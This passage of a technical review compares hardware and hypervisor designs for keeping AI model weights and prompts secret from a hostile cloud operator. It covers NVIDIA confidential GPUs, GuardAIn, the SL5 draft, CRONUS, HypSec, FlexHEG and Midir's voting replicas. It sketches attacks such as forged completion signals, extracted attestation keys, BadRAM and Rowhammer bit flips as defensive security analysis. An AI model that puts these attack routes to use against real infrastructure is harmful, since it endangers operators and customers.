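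One test of the firewall around the GPU's control registers used a program that acted as a hostile host and read all of the roughly 4.2 million positions in the register space. In ordinary mode, 7.94% returned a value, but in confidential mode only 1,042 positions (0.02%) did. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these do, and the paper asks it to explain why they must stay open.

The team then followed the six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

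| Data path | Protection | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's main firmware | Encrypted contents | The host can follow the commands' status, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop them |
| Memory transfers through that firmware | Encrypted contents | Timing can reveal the size of larger transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | The host can see that a fault has occurred |
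| Unified virtual memory, which gives processor and GPU one address space | Signed setup commands; encryption for the rest | The host can change the setup channel's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed commands | The host can read the commands and change the completion signals |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs | Not confirmed | Unknown, because the software is closed |

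None of the confirmed leaks gives the host a prompt or a weight directly. Most expose information about the traffic. Signatures limit what the host can do with the queue pointers, because the GPU rejects altered commands. The completion signals for erased memory are more worrying. The GPU's security processor can decrypt but not encrypt, so it sends these signals unprotected, and a forged one could presumably make the driver treat memory as erased before it is. The paper recommends encrypting the remaining control information and making response times less revealing. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

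There is the least independent evidence for the security of the CUDA path, which matters most to an AI customer because it carries the prompts, the weights and the model's computations. The team saw CUDA's software fetch the encryption keys the design calls for, but could not confirm how the software protects each kind of data.

The experiments also covered only one GPU, while customer A has four. Newer software lets a protected virtual machine use several H100s, but it encrypts only the traffic over PCIe, the bus between processor and GPU. Traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, stays unencrypted for performance reasons. If A's model spans four H100s, its intermediate results cross NVLink unencrypted. An operator would also have to check whether the software can divide one eight-GPU board between two protected virtual machines.

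Future systems may not need the staging buffer. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO are designed to let an attested device access a virtual machine's private memory directly, over an encrypted PCIe link. Linux gained initial support for link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590 still list only staging buffers for Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. Direct access would remove several of the exposed structures in the table. It would also let a compromised GPU reach more of the virtual machine's memory, which is a concern because *GPUBreach* describes an attack that spread from the GPU to its driver.

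### Accelerators that guard their own memory

In NVIDIA's arrangement, data passes through a protected environment on the host before it reaches another on the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the host forwards data it cannot read.

In *GuardAIn*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues changed the firmware of a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator to build a system that needs no trusted software or hardware on the host. They object to protected virtual machines because these add the guest's operating system to the trusted computing base, tie the design to particular processors and expose it to attacks on those processors.

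The host poses the greatest risk during decryption, because it could read the plaintext if it still had access to the accelerator's memory. In GuardAIn, the host loads the encrypted model and input, then requests that the accelerator run the model. The accelerator's firmware removes the host's access to that memory, verifies the requested operations, and only then decrypts the model and input. After the computation, the firmware encrypts the result before restoring the host's access.

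The host could still try to expose the weights by declaring the memory where they are stored as the output region, which the firmware might later unlock. GuardAIn's memory manager prevents this by rejecting any output region that overlaps memory already in use.

The host also prepares the list of operations, and could add one that copies weights into the answer. To prevent this, the model's owner computes an authentication code over the sequence of programs that make up the model. The user uses a separate key to authenticate that code and the programs' addresses in memory. The accelerator recomputes these values and stops if they don't match.

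The prototype ran several Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters with small slowdowns. The one change its design requires to the usual request path is that the user's browser, rather than the serving engine, turns the prompt into tokens, which the browser encrypts before sending.

| | SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA GPU | ACAI | GuardAIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted components on the host | Processor and its security firmware; guest operating system and driver | Processor; two monitors; guest operating system and driver | None |
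| How data reaches the accelerator | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Through memory closed to the hypervisor | Encrypted by its owner |
| What keeps the host out | Memory encryption and the GPU's firewall | The monitors' tables and the IOMMU | The accelerator's firmware |
| Tested with | One H100 | A GPU and an FPGA, on a simulated Arm platform | Ascend 910A |

GuardAIn's trusted base is smaller in one sense, but the accelerator's firmware now has to manage memory, schedule work, verify programs and encrypt data. On the Ascend chip, that firmware includes a minimal Linux kernel. A flaw in the firmware would defeat the whole design, because the host provides no second barrier. The paper also assumes that the cloud provider runs the key infrastructure that users rely on to recognize a genuine accelerator. This is awkward in a design that distrusts the provider, and users would be safer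 checking the accelerator's identity with its manufacturer.

The design leaves the model's layer structure visible to the host, although the owner can disguise the layers' names. It does not cover side channels or denial of service, and it limits each accelerator to one tenant at a time. This limit does not affect the example server, where no two customers share an accelerator.

### The SL5 standard and Blackwell

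Security Level 5 (SL5) is a target for AI systems to plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers. In a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) favour accelerators that protect themselves. They find that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment on the host processor. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that current products cannot stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to extract data. They cite NVIDIA's publications and report no tests, but their point about the host processor is consistent with Gu and colleagues' finding that the protected virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU in the previous generation.

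For accelerators that handle the most sensitive weights, the draft requires:

- an identity and a key store in hardware that the host cannot read, with attestation that a remote party can verify without trusting the host
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls and that even privileged host software cannot override
- removal of the host's access before decryption, and encryption before that access returns, as in GuardAIn
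- encrypted links between accelerators, which must authenticate one another without the host's help
- signature checks on firmware and on every program that the accelerator runs
- protection against physical tampering wherever data exists in readable form, including the compute cores

The draft points to two approaches against combined operations. One is the verified sequence of operations in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei accelerators that has the same first author as *GUARDAIN* and also keeps the host processor out of the trusted computing base. The other is to run the model as a few large fused programs verified in advance, so the host has fewer pieces to rearrange. Fused programs don't require the chip maker's cooperation but may make the operator's software more complex.

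Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for their target of 2028 or 2029. They urge AI companies to negotiate with chip makers while designs are still open, because hardware features take years to develop. They also want buyers to test a sample of each delivery, for instance by trying to read protected memory from the host. Buyers can use the same requirements for a newer generation, such as NVIDIA's Rubin. Faster encryption or wider link protection would not answer the draft's main criticism unless the accelerator also controlled its own memory isolation.

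### Physical attacks and forged attestation

SEV-SNP relies on whoever houses the server not to tamper with the chips. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor. Customers must therefore trust that company with the hardware even though they don't trust its software.

Three recent attacks, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, show the risk of that trust. Asad and colleagues describe them as practical attacks on current protected environments, which work by intercepting traffic to memory or making different addresses refer to the same memory. The researchers think the results confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. That is a fair reading of what AMD promises, but it does little to help customers who bought confidential computing because they did not trust the operator. AMD has responded to part of the problem with its current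 firmware, which checks for duplicate memory addresses at startup and records in the attestation report that it did so.

Firmware flaws have also broken attestation. On first-generation SEV-SNP processors, researchers chained several flaws to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and could then forge attestation reports.

The threat model for the example server excludes physical tampering with that server. But if customer A's key service accepts a report from any genuine AMD processor, A also depends on the security of every other such processor. An attacker who extracted a signing key from one of them could forge a report describing a fake protected environment and receive A's weights there. A can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from chips that the provider has registered for the service, requiring current firmware and checking for revoked certificates.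 These measures would not help if the attacker extracted the key from a registered chip.

### Monitoring a guest that the operator cannot read

A conventional hypervisor can inspect a guest's memory for malicious software. Confidential computing prevents this, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that protected environments also disable breakpoints, traces and performance counters. If an attacker takes over the guest's serving engine through a malicious request, the encryption that protects the guest from the hypervisor also hides the attacker from the operator.

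The inspector can run inside the protected virtual machine as part of the measured image, so that customer A can audit it before releasing any keys. SEV-SNP supports several privilege levels within a guest, so a small monitor can run with more privilege than the guest's own kernel. Honeycomb, a 2023 research system that Gu and colleagues cite, inspects earlier, by analysing GPU programs before they load. However, an inspector that can read the guest's memory can also read its prompts, so it joins the trusted computing base and should be able to report only a few agreed facts to the operator.

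Some controls work without inspecting the guest. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware limit on the data that can leave the systems holding the weights. This works because weights are normally much larger than answers. At 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying 1 terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, even if nobody noticed the theft and no legitimate traffic shared the link.

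### The two customers again

Suppose both customers on the eight-accelerator server now use protected virtual machines and confidential GPUs, and the attacker still controls the hypervisor. The published tests do not cover this configuration, so what follows is an inference from the designs and the single-GPU experiments.

The attacker can no longer read A's prompts by mapping A's pages into his own tables, because he sees only encrypted data. If he points one of B's accelerators at A's memory, he gets at most the contents of a staging buffer, encrypted with keys that B does not have. If he takes an accelerator from A and gives it to B, the reset should erase its keys and memory first. The cluster scheduler can still move A's workload to a server of the attacker's choice, but the key service will not send the weights there unless the server passes attestation.

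Secrecy is therefore much stronger, but not complete. The attacker can still observe timing and traffic volumes, exploit side channels, and read some information about GPU commands. The unencrypted NVLink connections are another risk if they also control the switches between the GPUs.

SEV-SNP also improves correctness by preventing the attacker from silently altering vLLM's block table in main memory. The attacker may still be able to repeat or drop some GPU control commands, and nobody outside NVIDIA has confirmed how well the CUDA path resists tampering. Bugs in A's own serving engine remain as dangerous as before.

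Confidential computing does not improve availability, and it gives the attacker a few new ways to stop a virtual machine. Tampering that the hardware detects may crash the guest, and A cannot restart if the attacker blocks the connection to the key service or to NVIDIA's certificate service. Running a second copy of A's service on another server would keep A's users connected, unless the attacker also controls the hypervisor there or the scheduler that manages both servers.

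## Splitting control among separate processors and small components

Confidential computing keeps the hypervisor away from customers' data but leaves most of its other powers intact. A designer can also divide those powers, so that an attacker who takes over one controller gains only some of them. One design keeps a small trusted core and treats the rest of the hypervisor as hostile. Other designs move control to a separate processor, or give each accelerator or workload its own containment domain.

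### A small core beneath the hypervisor

Most of a hypervisor's code doesn't need to see customers' data. For example, Linux's scheduler, which has more than 20,000 lines, has to pick a processor core for a virtual machine but doesn't need the contents of the virtual machine's registers. *Protecting Cloud Virtual Machines from Commodity Hypervisor and Host Operating System Exploits* (Li, Koh and Nieh, 2019) presents HypSec, a design that uses this observation to split KVM in two. A "corevisor" of a few thousand lines controls all access to virtual machines' registers and memory. A much larger "hostvisor", which includes Linux, handles scheduling, memory allocation and devices.

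The corevisor runs at the processor's hypervisor privilege level, and the hostvisor runs at a lower one. Customer A's virtual machine runs as follows:

1. The hostvisor picks a processor core and calls the corevisor to start the virtual machine on it.
2. The corevisor saves the hostvisor's registers, loads those of the virtual machine and starts it.
3. When an interrupt or exception stops the virtual machine, the hardware passes control to the corevisor.
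4. The corevisor stores the virtual machine's registers in its own memory and, if necessary, returns control to the hostvisor. If the virtual machine has requested a service from the hostvisor, the corevisor copies over only the values that the request needs.

The corevisor also controls the nested page tables and the IOMMU, so an attacker who takes over the hostvisor cannot map A's pages into his own tables. If the hostvisor needs to move a virtual machine to another server, the corevisor gives the hostvisor an encrypted copy. The attacker can still refuse to schedule A's virtual machine, and HypSec does not defend against side channels. An attacker who takes over the corevisor can read and change everything on the server.

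HypSec protects memory with page tables rather than encryption, so it doesn't need confidential-computing hardware. But it relies on the hostvisor's code to set up the hardware and install the corevisor before the network comes up, and Li and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the code at that point. An attacker who had already replaced the boot firmware through the BMC could presumably defeat HypSec's protections.

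The design also relies on virtual machines to encrypt the data they send to devices. That works for disks and network cards, which can handle encrypted data, but a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data. On the example server, the corevisor would also have to control which virtual machine can access each accelerator's memory.

### Moving control to another processor

A trusted core that shares a processor with hostile software may leak secrets through the caches they both use. In *HyperTEE*, Bai, Li and colleagues avoid this by adding a management processor with its own memory to the chip. This processor handles 16 operations for managing protected programs, such as creating them, allocating their memory and signing their attestation reports. The main processors still run the programs.

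A program requests one of these operations through EMCall, trusted firmware on the main processors. EMCall attaches the caller's identity, so one program cannot pose as another, and places the request in a mailbox. The management processor checks the request and carries it out. It can read all of the main processors' memory, but they cannot read its memory.

This separation also prevents a kind of leak that memory encryption does not. An operating system that manages a protected program's memory can infer the program's secrets by tracking which pages it requests, or by moving pages to disk and tracking which ones the program needs back. HyperTEE hides allocations behind a pool of memory and chooses at random which pages to move. In general processor benchmarks on a prototype built from reprogrammable chips, protected programs ran 2.0% slower on average and ordinary programs 1.9% slower.

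A hostile operating system can still deny service, an attack that Bai and colleagues exclude from their threat model. An attacker who took over EMCall could presumably forge a caller's identity, and one who took over the management processor would have access to every protected program on the chip.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to accelerators. In its design, called HETEE, a separate computer called the security controller manages the PCIe switches between a server and its accelerators. The server can access only the accelerators that the controller allows. When a user submits an encrypted job, the controller disconnects an accelerator from the server, resets it to clear its memory, decrypts the job and runs it. When the accelerator is no longer needed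 for protected work, the controller can return it to the server.

A hypervisor in the server handles only the encrypted job and can observe little more than how long it takes. Zhu and colleagues built part of the design, using a reprogrammable chip as the controller and NVIDIA GPUs as the accelerators. Throughput fell by 12.34% on average when the system ran neural networks and by 9.87% when it trained them.

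HETEE needs no changes to processors or accelerators, but its controller is larger than the corevisor. The controller runs the GPU drivers and CUDA software and handles every user's decrypted job, so a flaw in one of those drivers could expose all of the protected work. HETEE's switches also control only PCIe traffic. The H100s in the example server can also exchange data over NVLink, so the operator would have to control those connections separately.

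### An interlock in front of each accelerator

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes placing a separate processor on the accelerator's data path so that AI developers can prove to regulators or other governments how they use their accelerators. The design, FlexHEG, could also limit a hostile hypervisor, because all data and instructions for the accelerator must pass through a component called the interlock. A small "Guarantee Processor" inspects this traffic and can block it. An enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering surrounds the accelerator and both components.

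The Guarantee Processors also decide which accelerators can exchange data. Each processor receives a list of permitted partners, generates a random key for its outgoing traffic and sends that key, encrypted, to each partner. If a hypervisor redirected the traffic to a different accelerator, that accelerator could not decrypt it.

This could protect the NVLink traffic that NVIDIA's confidential computing leaves unencrypted on the H100. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by comparing the work of encryption with an H100's computing power. They assume 900 gigabytes of NVLink traffic per second, about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole chip:

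(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

Dedicated encryption hardware might reduce this figure, which is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a measurement.

A compromised interlock could expose traffic from more than its own accelerator. Each accelerator uses one key for all its outgoing traffic, so every recipient holds a copy. If customer A's four accelerators all communicate with one another, an attacker who extracted the keys from one interlock could read or forge traffic from all four, provided the attacker could also reach the links. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past traffic with a private key. This would help expose forgeries but would not stop the attacker from reading the data. Customer B's accelerators would use different keys, so the stolen keys would not expose their traffic.

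Building the interlock into accelerators would take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated FlexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Replacing the network card would be faster. Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards as a security boundary between virtual machines. But a network card handles traffic to the wider cluster, so data that two GPUs in the same server exchange over NVLink would bypass it.

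### One domain per accelerator

A conventional kernel runs the drivers for all its accelerators together, so a flaw in one driver can expose every accelerator. *CRONUS* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues) instead gives each accelerator its own small operating system in a separate partition. It uses Arm's TrustZone, which divides a machine into a normal world and a secure world. The ordinary operating system and hypervisor run in the normal world and cannot read the secure world's memory. A partition manager inside the secure world keeps the partitions apart.

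GPU drivers remain vulnerable under CRONUS. The NVIDIA partition still contains 52,912 lines of driver code, down from 194,927. At the bug rate that Gouveia and colleagues cite for well-tested software, this would mean about 53 to 847 undetected bugs. An attacker who exploited one would gain control of that partition but not its neighbours. If all the drivers ran in a single trusted kernel, every customer would have to trust 418,528 lines.

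A program that uses both the processor and a GPU now spans two partitions, and switching between them is slow. CRONUS reduces the delay with a queue in memory that only the two partitions can access. The processor's part of the program adds requests to the queue and continues working until it needs a result. Because the normal world cannot reach the queue, a hostile hypervisor cannot reorder or replay the requests.

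Separate partitions also make it possible to restart one accelerator without stopping the others. This creates a risk, because an attacker could deliberately crash a partition and load malicious software in its place. A program elsewhere might then keep sending data to the replacement. CRONUS handles a crash in four steps:

1. The partition manager cancels the other partitions' access to memory they shared with the failed one.
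2. It has the contents of the accelerator and the shared memory erased.
3. It loads a fresh operating system into the partition.
4. If a program still tries to use the old shared memory, the hardware raises a fault and the program receives a signal that its partner has failed. This also prevents the program from waiting forever for a lock that the crashed software held.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues ran two matrix computations in separate partitions and caused a crash. After recovery, they resubmitted the failed task, which needed time to initialize before it returned to full speed. They measured that rebooting the whole machine took about two minutes. In the paper's introduction, they state that restarting a single partition takes hundreds of milliseconds.

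The crash test ran on an emulator that could not use a real GPU, so the researchers replaced each GPU task with a loop that ran for the real computation's recorded time. The experiment tested the recovery procedure, but not whether a real GPU returns to a clean state after a crash.

The researchers measured speed on another prototype, which used real NVIDIA GPUs. General GPU benchmarks took less than 7.1% longer than without protection, and training four neural networks took less than 0.8% longer. That prototype's emulator lacked the Arm feature that CRONUS uses to isolate partitions, so the team used ordinary address spaces instead. No experiment combined real GPUs with the intended isolation, so the slowdown on a real Arm server could differ.

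### Domains inside domains

Customers may also want to confine software inside their own virtual machines, such as a serving engine from another company. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lets software create containment domains for this purpose. Its monitor runs beneath all other software and controls access through capabilities, which are protected tokens that each name a resource and the operations the holder may perform on it. Any domain can create another inside itself and give the new domain some of its own capabilities.

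In the paper's example, a user does not trust the program that runs a language model, and the model's owner does not trust the user or the cloud provider. The hypervisor creates a domain for the user's virtual machine, which then creates a smaller domain for the model. Only the model's domain can access the memory that holds the weights, so neither the user nor the hypervisor can read them. The model's domain can connect to other software only as its capabilities allow, so it cannot send the user's prompts to an outsider. The monitor signs a report showing which resources each domain shares, and the user and the model's owner can both check it before they hand over their data.

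In this test, the model ran 2% slower than on ordinary Linux. Tyche works on standard x86 processors and does not need their confidential-computing features, but its current version does not protect memory from physical attacks.

Under Tyche, a malicious serving engine inside the guest could still give wrong answers, but it would have far fewer ways to leak prompts. Tyche does not guarantee that the service stays up, because a domain's creator can always take back the memory and processor cores it lent. A hostile hypervisor can therefore still stop everything inside the domains it created.

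### The two customers under CRONUS

Suppose the example server ran CRONUS, with customer A's model on accelerators 1 to 4 and customer B's on accelerators 5 to 8. The server would need Arm processors or an equivalent, because when Jiang and colleagues wrote their paper, AMD's protected virtual machines lacked some features CRONUS requires. What follows is an inference from the design.

An attacker who controls the hypervisor is confined to the normal world and cannot read either customer's memory or take over an accelerator assigned to the secure world. The attacker can still stop both services, because the normal world schedules the work and CRONUS does not defend against denial of service.

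Suppose instead that the attacker exploits the driver for accelerator 5. He gains that accelerator's part of B's weights and any data that B's other partitions share with it. Customer A is safe at first. But if B's program on the main processor uses whatever accelerator 5 returns without checking it, the attacker may be able to take over that program too, much as *GPUBreach* used unchecked data to attack a driver.

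From there, he could reach A through the operating system that manages the main processor's partition. CRONUS uses one partition per device, so in the simplest arrangement the eight accelerators would remain separate, but both customers' processor programs, which feed the accelerators, would share a partition. A flaw in that partition's operating system, which has about 12,000 lines of code, could expose A's prompts. An operator could reduce this risk by giving each customer a separate processor and partition, if the hardware allowed it.

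An attacker who takes over the partition manager can connect any partition to any other. This gives the attacker both customers' data and all eight accelerators, just as on a conventional server.

### The component that sets the boundaries

The other designs have a similar weakness.

| Design | What sets the boundaries | What an attacker who controls it can reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypSec | Corevisor | Every virtual machine on the server | Modified KVM on Arm hardware |
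| HyperTEE | Management processor and EMCall | Every protected program on the chip | Prototype on reprogrammable chips |
| HETEE | Security controller | Every protected job on its accelerators | Partial prototype with NVIDIA GPUs |
| FlexHEG interlock | One Guarantee Processor per accelerator or group | Its accelerators and the traffic of their partners | Design and cost estimates |
| CRONUS | Partition manager and secure monitor | Every partition on the server | Emulated Arm machines, one with real GPUs |
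| Tyche | Monitor | Every domain on the server | Working system on x86 and a RISC-V prototype |

Boundaries have to change while a server is running, because customers come and go and virtual machines need more or less memory, so some component must be able to change them. If it can act alone, an attacker who controls it can open A's memory to B. As with page tables, putting a supervisor beneath it just gives the supervisor the same power. Gouveia and colleagues apply this argument to firmware, such as Intel's SGX, as well as to software.

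FlexHEG comes closest to avoiding the problem because each accelerator can have its own Guarantee Processor. But anyone who can update all the processors can compromise them all. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processors accept an update only when enough designated stakeholders have approved it.

An operator could also fix the boundaries in advance. CRONUS does this for devices by reading the hardware configuration once at startup, so adding or removing an accelerator requires a restart. If A and B each rented four accelerators for a year, these restarts would be a minor inconvenience. But the boot firmware and the BMC could still change the configuration before startup, and CRONUS's partition manager has to change memory mappings while the server runs. Midir keeps the boundaries flexible but requires several controllers to agree on each change.

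### Whether a verified core is good enough

Splitting may still be sufficient if the component that sets the boundaries is small enough to verify. Every design has to trust some component. Midir itself depends on a small hardware component that counts the votes, which Gouveia and colleagues assume is too simple to fail. A defender of HypSec could reasonably make the same assumption about the corevisor, especially as a single core avoids the overhead of running several controllers.

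A small core can still be vulnerable. At the rate Gouveia and colleagues cite, 4,000 lines of code would contain 4 to 64 undetected bugs, and an attacker might need only one. Li and colleagues assumed that the corevisor had no vulnerabilities and suggested that it might be small enough for formal verification, in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

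The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to a few basic functions. Its developers proved that its C code does only what an abstract specification permits. Any rule that holds for every behaviour the specification permits, such as "B's tables never contain A's private pages", therefore also holds for the code.

Secrecy requires a further proof because it concerns pairs of runs. If two runs differ only in A's secrets, B must not be able to tell them apart. seL4's developers later proved such a property for suitably configured systems, but the proof does not cover timing leaks.

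SeKVM adds verification to HypSec's division of KVM. Its developers proved that the trusted core protects the secrecy and integrity of virtual machines' data even if an attacker controls the rest of the hypervisor. The main practical benefit of splitting the hypervisor first is that they didn't have to verify Linux, because the proof holds however the untrusted part behaves. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a hostile scheduler will ever run A's virtual machine.

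Researchers have also begun to verify commercial confidential computing. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for AMD's SEV. It formally defines availability too, but does not report proving it for SEV.

All these proofs depend on assumptions about the machine. For seL4, the main ones are that the hardware behaves as the proof's model describes, that startup code and other unverified parts are correct, and that devices cannot overwrite the kernel through DMA. The operator must also configure the system correctly, because if they mistakenly give B access to A's memory, even a verified kernel will allow that access.

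Gouveia and colleagues point to two ways even a verified kernel such as seL4 can fail. One is a hardware fault. Suppose A owns page 1000, and the core correctly writes 1001 in B's page table. In binary, the two numbers differ only in the last digit, so a single flipped bit would give B access to A's page. The code would still be correct, but the memory would no longer hold what it wrote. Rowhammer can cause such flips, sometimes even with error correction on, as *GPUThor* showed on a GPU.

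The proof's model of the hardware can also be wrong. A model might treat pages 1000 and 2000 as separate pieces of memory, and the core might correctly give one to customer A and the other to customer B. After a physical attack such as BadRAM, both customers could be using the same physical memory, and a proof that relied on that model would not reveal it.

An attacker might also replace the verified code. In HypSec, the cloud provider signs the program that contains the corevisor, so someone who steals the signing key could install a different corevisor at the next restart. The proof applies only to the verified version, so the signing key and the update process are also part of the trusted computing base.

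A verified core is therefore a reasonable single point of failure if it is small and the attacker can exploit only software bugs. The corevisor meets the size condition much better than HETEE's controller, which includes GPU drivers and CUDA software. Hardware faults are harder to accept because nothing independently checks a single core's decisions. For the Guarantee Processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and vote when their results differ. They also warn that each additional processor gives an attacker another component to compromise and use for sabotage.

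## Requiring several controllers to agree on each privileged operation

In Midir, several hypervisor replicas set a machine's boundaries and can change them only by voting. Gouveia and colleagues designed it for manycore chips, which have many processors on one piece of silicon. Midir's trusted hardware checks permissions and counts votes, but it runs no software and does not decide who should have access to what.

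Earlier research systems such as M3 also used hardware to isolate a chip's processors from each other, but a single kernel configured that hardware. Midir's main new idea is to have several controllers vote on the configuration.

### Tiles and the T2H2 unit

A manycore chip consists of tiles that communicate over an on-chip network. A tile typically holds either a processor core with its private caches or part of a shared cache. Midir places a small hardware unit called T2H2 between each tile and the network, so software can reach anything outside its tile only through that unit.

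T2H2 controls access with a set of capability registers. One register might hold a capability to read and write the 4,096 bytes starting at a certain address. To write outside its tile, a program names a register and supplies an address and a value. T2H2 checks that the capability covers the address and permits writing, then forwards the write to the network. If the check fails, it silently drops the write.

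Accesses inside a tile do not pass through T2H2, so they run at full speed. However, Midir does not protect programs on the same tile from one another, which makes the tile its smallest containment domain. An attacker who exploits one program may gain everything in its tile, plus the outside resources that the tile has capabilities for.

T2H2 also contains voters. Processors usually control memory and devices by writing to particular addresses, so a voter only has to handle writes. If two replicas request that 1 be written to an address and the third requests 0, a voter with a quorum of two writes 1. To use a voter, each replica needs a capability that contains its identifier. T2H2 attaches this identifier to every vote, so a compromised replica cannot vote as another replica.

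The capability registers can be written only through a voter, so even software with the highest privileges on a tile cannot change that tile's capabilities alone.

The hypervisor replicas run on their own tiles and configure the other tiles remotely. A library on a customer's tile can handle most everyday work, such as switching between programs. The design needs 2*f* + 1 replicas and a quorum of *f* + 1, the same numbers as protocols with a trusted counter. It can use this few replicas because the voter holds a single copy of each proposal. All replicas read that copy, so a compromised leader cannot show them different proposals.

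Midir assumes that attackers compromise at most *f* tiles during a given period and that the on-chip network eventually delivers messages unaltered. Delays cannot make the replicas carry out conflicting operations, but the system makes progress only when messages arrive promptly for long enough. T2H2 may crash but must never misbehave. A crash cuts its tile off from the network, so the tile counts towards *f*. Gouveia and colleagues do not explain how voting would continue if the crashed T2H2 held a voter that every replica needed.

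### Agreeing on the request

Programs request operations from a hypervisor by making system calls. In Midir, the replicas first agree on which call to execute, then vote on every critical step in carrying it out.

The first phase works as follows:

1. The client, meaning the program that makes the call, writes its request in a buffer that the replicas can read but only the client can write. The replicas therefore know who made the request without checking a signature.
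2. The replicas read the sequence number of a voter reserved for this phase. They divide it by the number of replicas, and the remainder identifies the leader.
3. The leader proposes the request to the voter, together with the current sequence number of every other voter that the call will use. Once the leader marks the proposal as complete, the voter prevents any change to it.
4. The other replicas compare the proposal with the client's buffer and the voters' sequence numbers, and then agree or disagree.
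5. If *f* + 1 replicas agree, the voter writes the request in a log that all the replicas can read.

The log lets a replica that has fallen behind catch up. With three replicas, a compromised replica and one correct replica could form a quorum and agree on a call while the third was still busy. If the compromised replica then stopped responding, the correct replica that had agreed to the call could not finish it alone. The third replica can read what it missed from the log and help finish the call.

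This phase cannot always identify who is at fault. A malicious client can change its request after the leader has copied it, so that the other replicas find a mismatch and reject an honest leader's proposal. The replicas cannot distinguish this from a leader that invented a request. Digital signatures would show who was at fault, but on a chip they would take far longer than sending the message. Midir instead moves to the next leader, which handles other clients' requests before returning to the suspicious request. If a client's requests fail under every leader, the replicas exclude the client.

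### Voting on the critical steps

In the second phase, every replica executes the logged call and submits the call's critical steps to the voters in the same order. When a program moves onto a tile, these steps include resetting the tile and installing the program's capabilities. Ordinary bookkeeping inside each replica does not require a vote.

Hypervisor replicas must also vote on each reply to a customer. Each replica serves several customers and may hold information about one that another should not see. If a compromised replica could reply alone, it could hide one customer's information in a reply to another. The vote prevents this by allowing only replies that a quorum supports, but it does not stop a replica from leaking information through timing.

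Sequence numbers keep the replicas synchronized. If the replicas agree in the first phase that a voter's next number is 40, the call's first step on that voter uses 40 and the second uses 41. A replica that falls behind can compare the voter's current number with 40 to see how far the others have progressed. The voter ignores votes with old numbers, so a late vote cannot count towards the wrong step.

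Errors complicate this count because the replicas may have to repeat a step. When any replica disagrees with the majority, the voter stops accepting new votes and keeps the existing ones for inspection. If *f* + 1 replicas agreed, the operation still takes effect. The replicas then record the failed or disputed vote in an error log, which has its own voter, and vote to reset the suspended voter. The reset clears the old votes and advances the sequence number by one.

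Midir requires correct replicas to log the error before they reset the voter. Otherwise, with three replicas, a compromised replica could cause a vote to fail, then get one correct replica to join it in resetting the voter immediately. The third replica would find a higher sequence number and no record of the failure. It could easily treat the step as successful, and the other correct replica would have no proof that the step had failed.

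Gouveia and colleagues state five principles that correct replicas must follow:

1. They refuse any operation that would give two replicas the same identifier on a voter. Otherwise one compromised replica could vote twice.
2. They refuse to grant direct write access to anything that only a vote should change.
3. They take part in votes on critical steps only for the call they are currently executing. This prevents a compromised leader from drawing them into the next call too early.
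4. They let no operation succeed without at least one correct replica. A quorum of *f* + 1 ensures this, provided that no replica can vote twice.
5. They reset a voter after an error only once the error is in the log.

The hardware enforces the quorum, but the first two principles depend on the replicas' software. A bug that made two of three replicas approve a second identifier for the same replica would undermine every later vote.

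The journal version of the paper gives an informal proof that correct replicas execute the same calls in the same order and eventually handle every correct client's request. This is weaker evidence than seL4's machine-checked proof. The Midir protocol is also more complicated than its small voter suggests, because much of the difficulty is in recovering from disagreement.

### One buffer or several

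The team built two kinds of voter. One, the single-buffer voter, stores only the leader's proposal, and each replica marks whether it agrees. If *f* + 1 replicas disagree, the voter discards the proposal. If too few respond in time, the replicas record the timeout and try again under the next leader. At most *f* leaders can be compromised, so a correct replica leads after at most *f* repeats.

An *n*-buffer voter has a separate buffer for each replica. Every replica submits the complete operation it proposes, and the voter acts as soon as *f* + 1 submissions match. A bad proposal does not force a repeat, but the voter needs more storage and must compare whole operations rather than marks.

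In their 2020 preprint, Gouveia and colleagues list the hardware that each voter needs for *f* = 1. They built the voters on an FPGA, whose look-up tables perform logic and whose registers store data. The figures below exclude the circuits that connect a voter to the rest of the chip.

| | Single-buffer voter | *n*-buffer voter |
|---|---|---|
| Complete proposals it stores | The leader's | One from each replica |
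| What it counts | Marks for or against | Matching proposals |
| After a bad proposal by the leader | Replicas vote again under a new leader | No repeat if *f* + 1 others match |
| Look-up tables | 2,230 | 4,438 |
| Registers | 3,994 | 6,228 |

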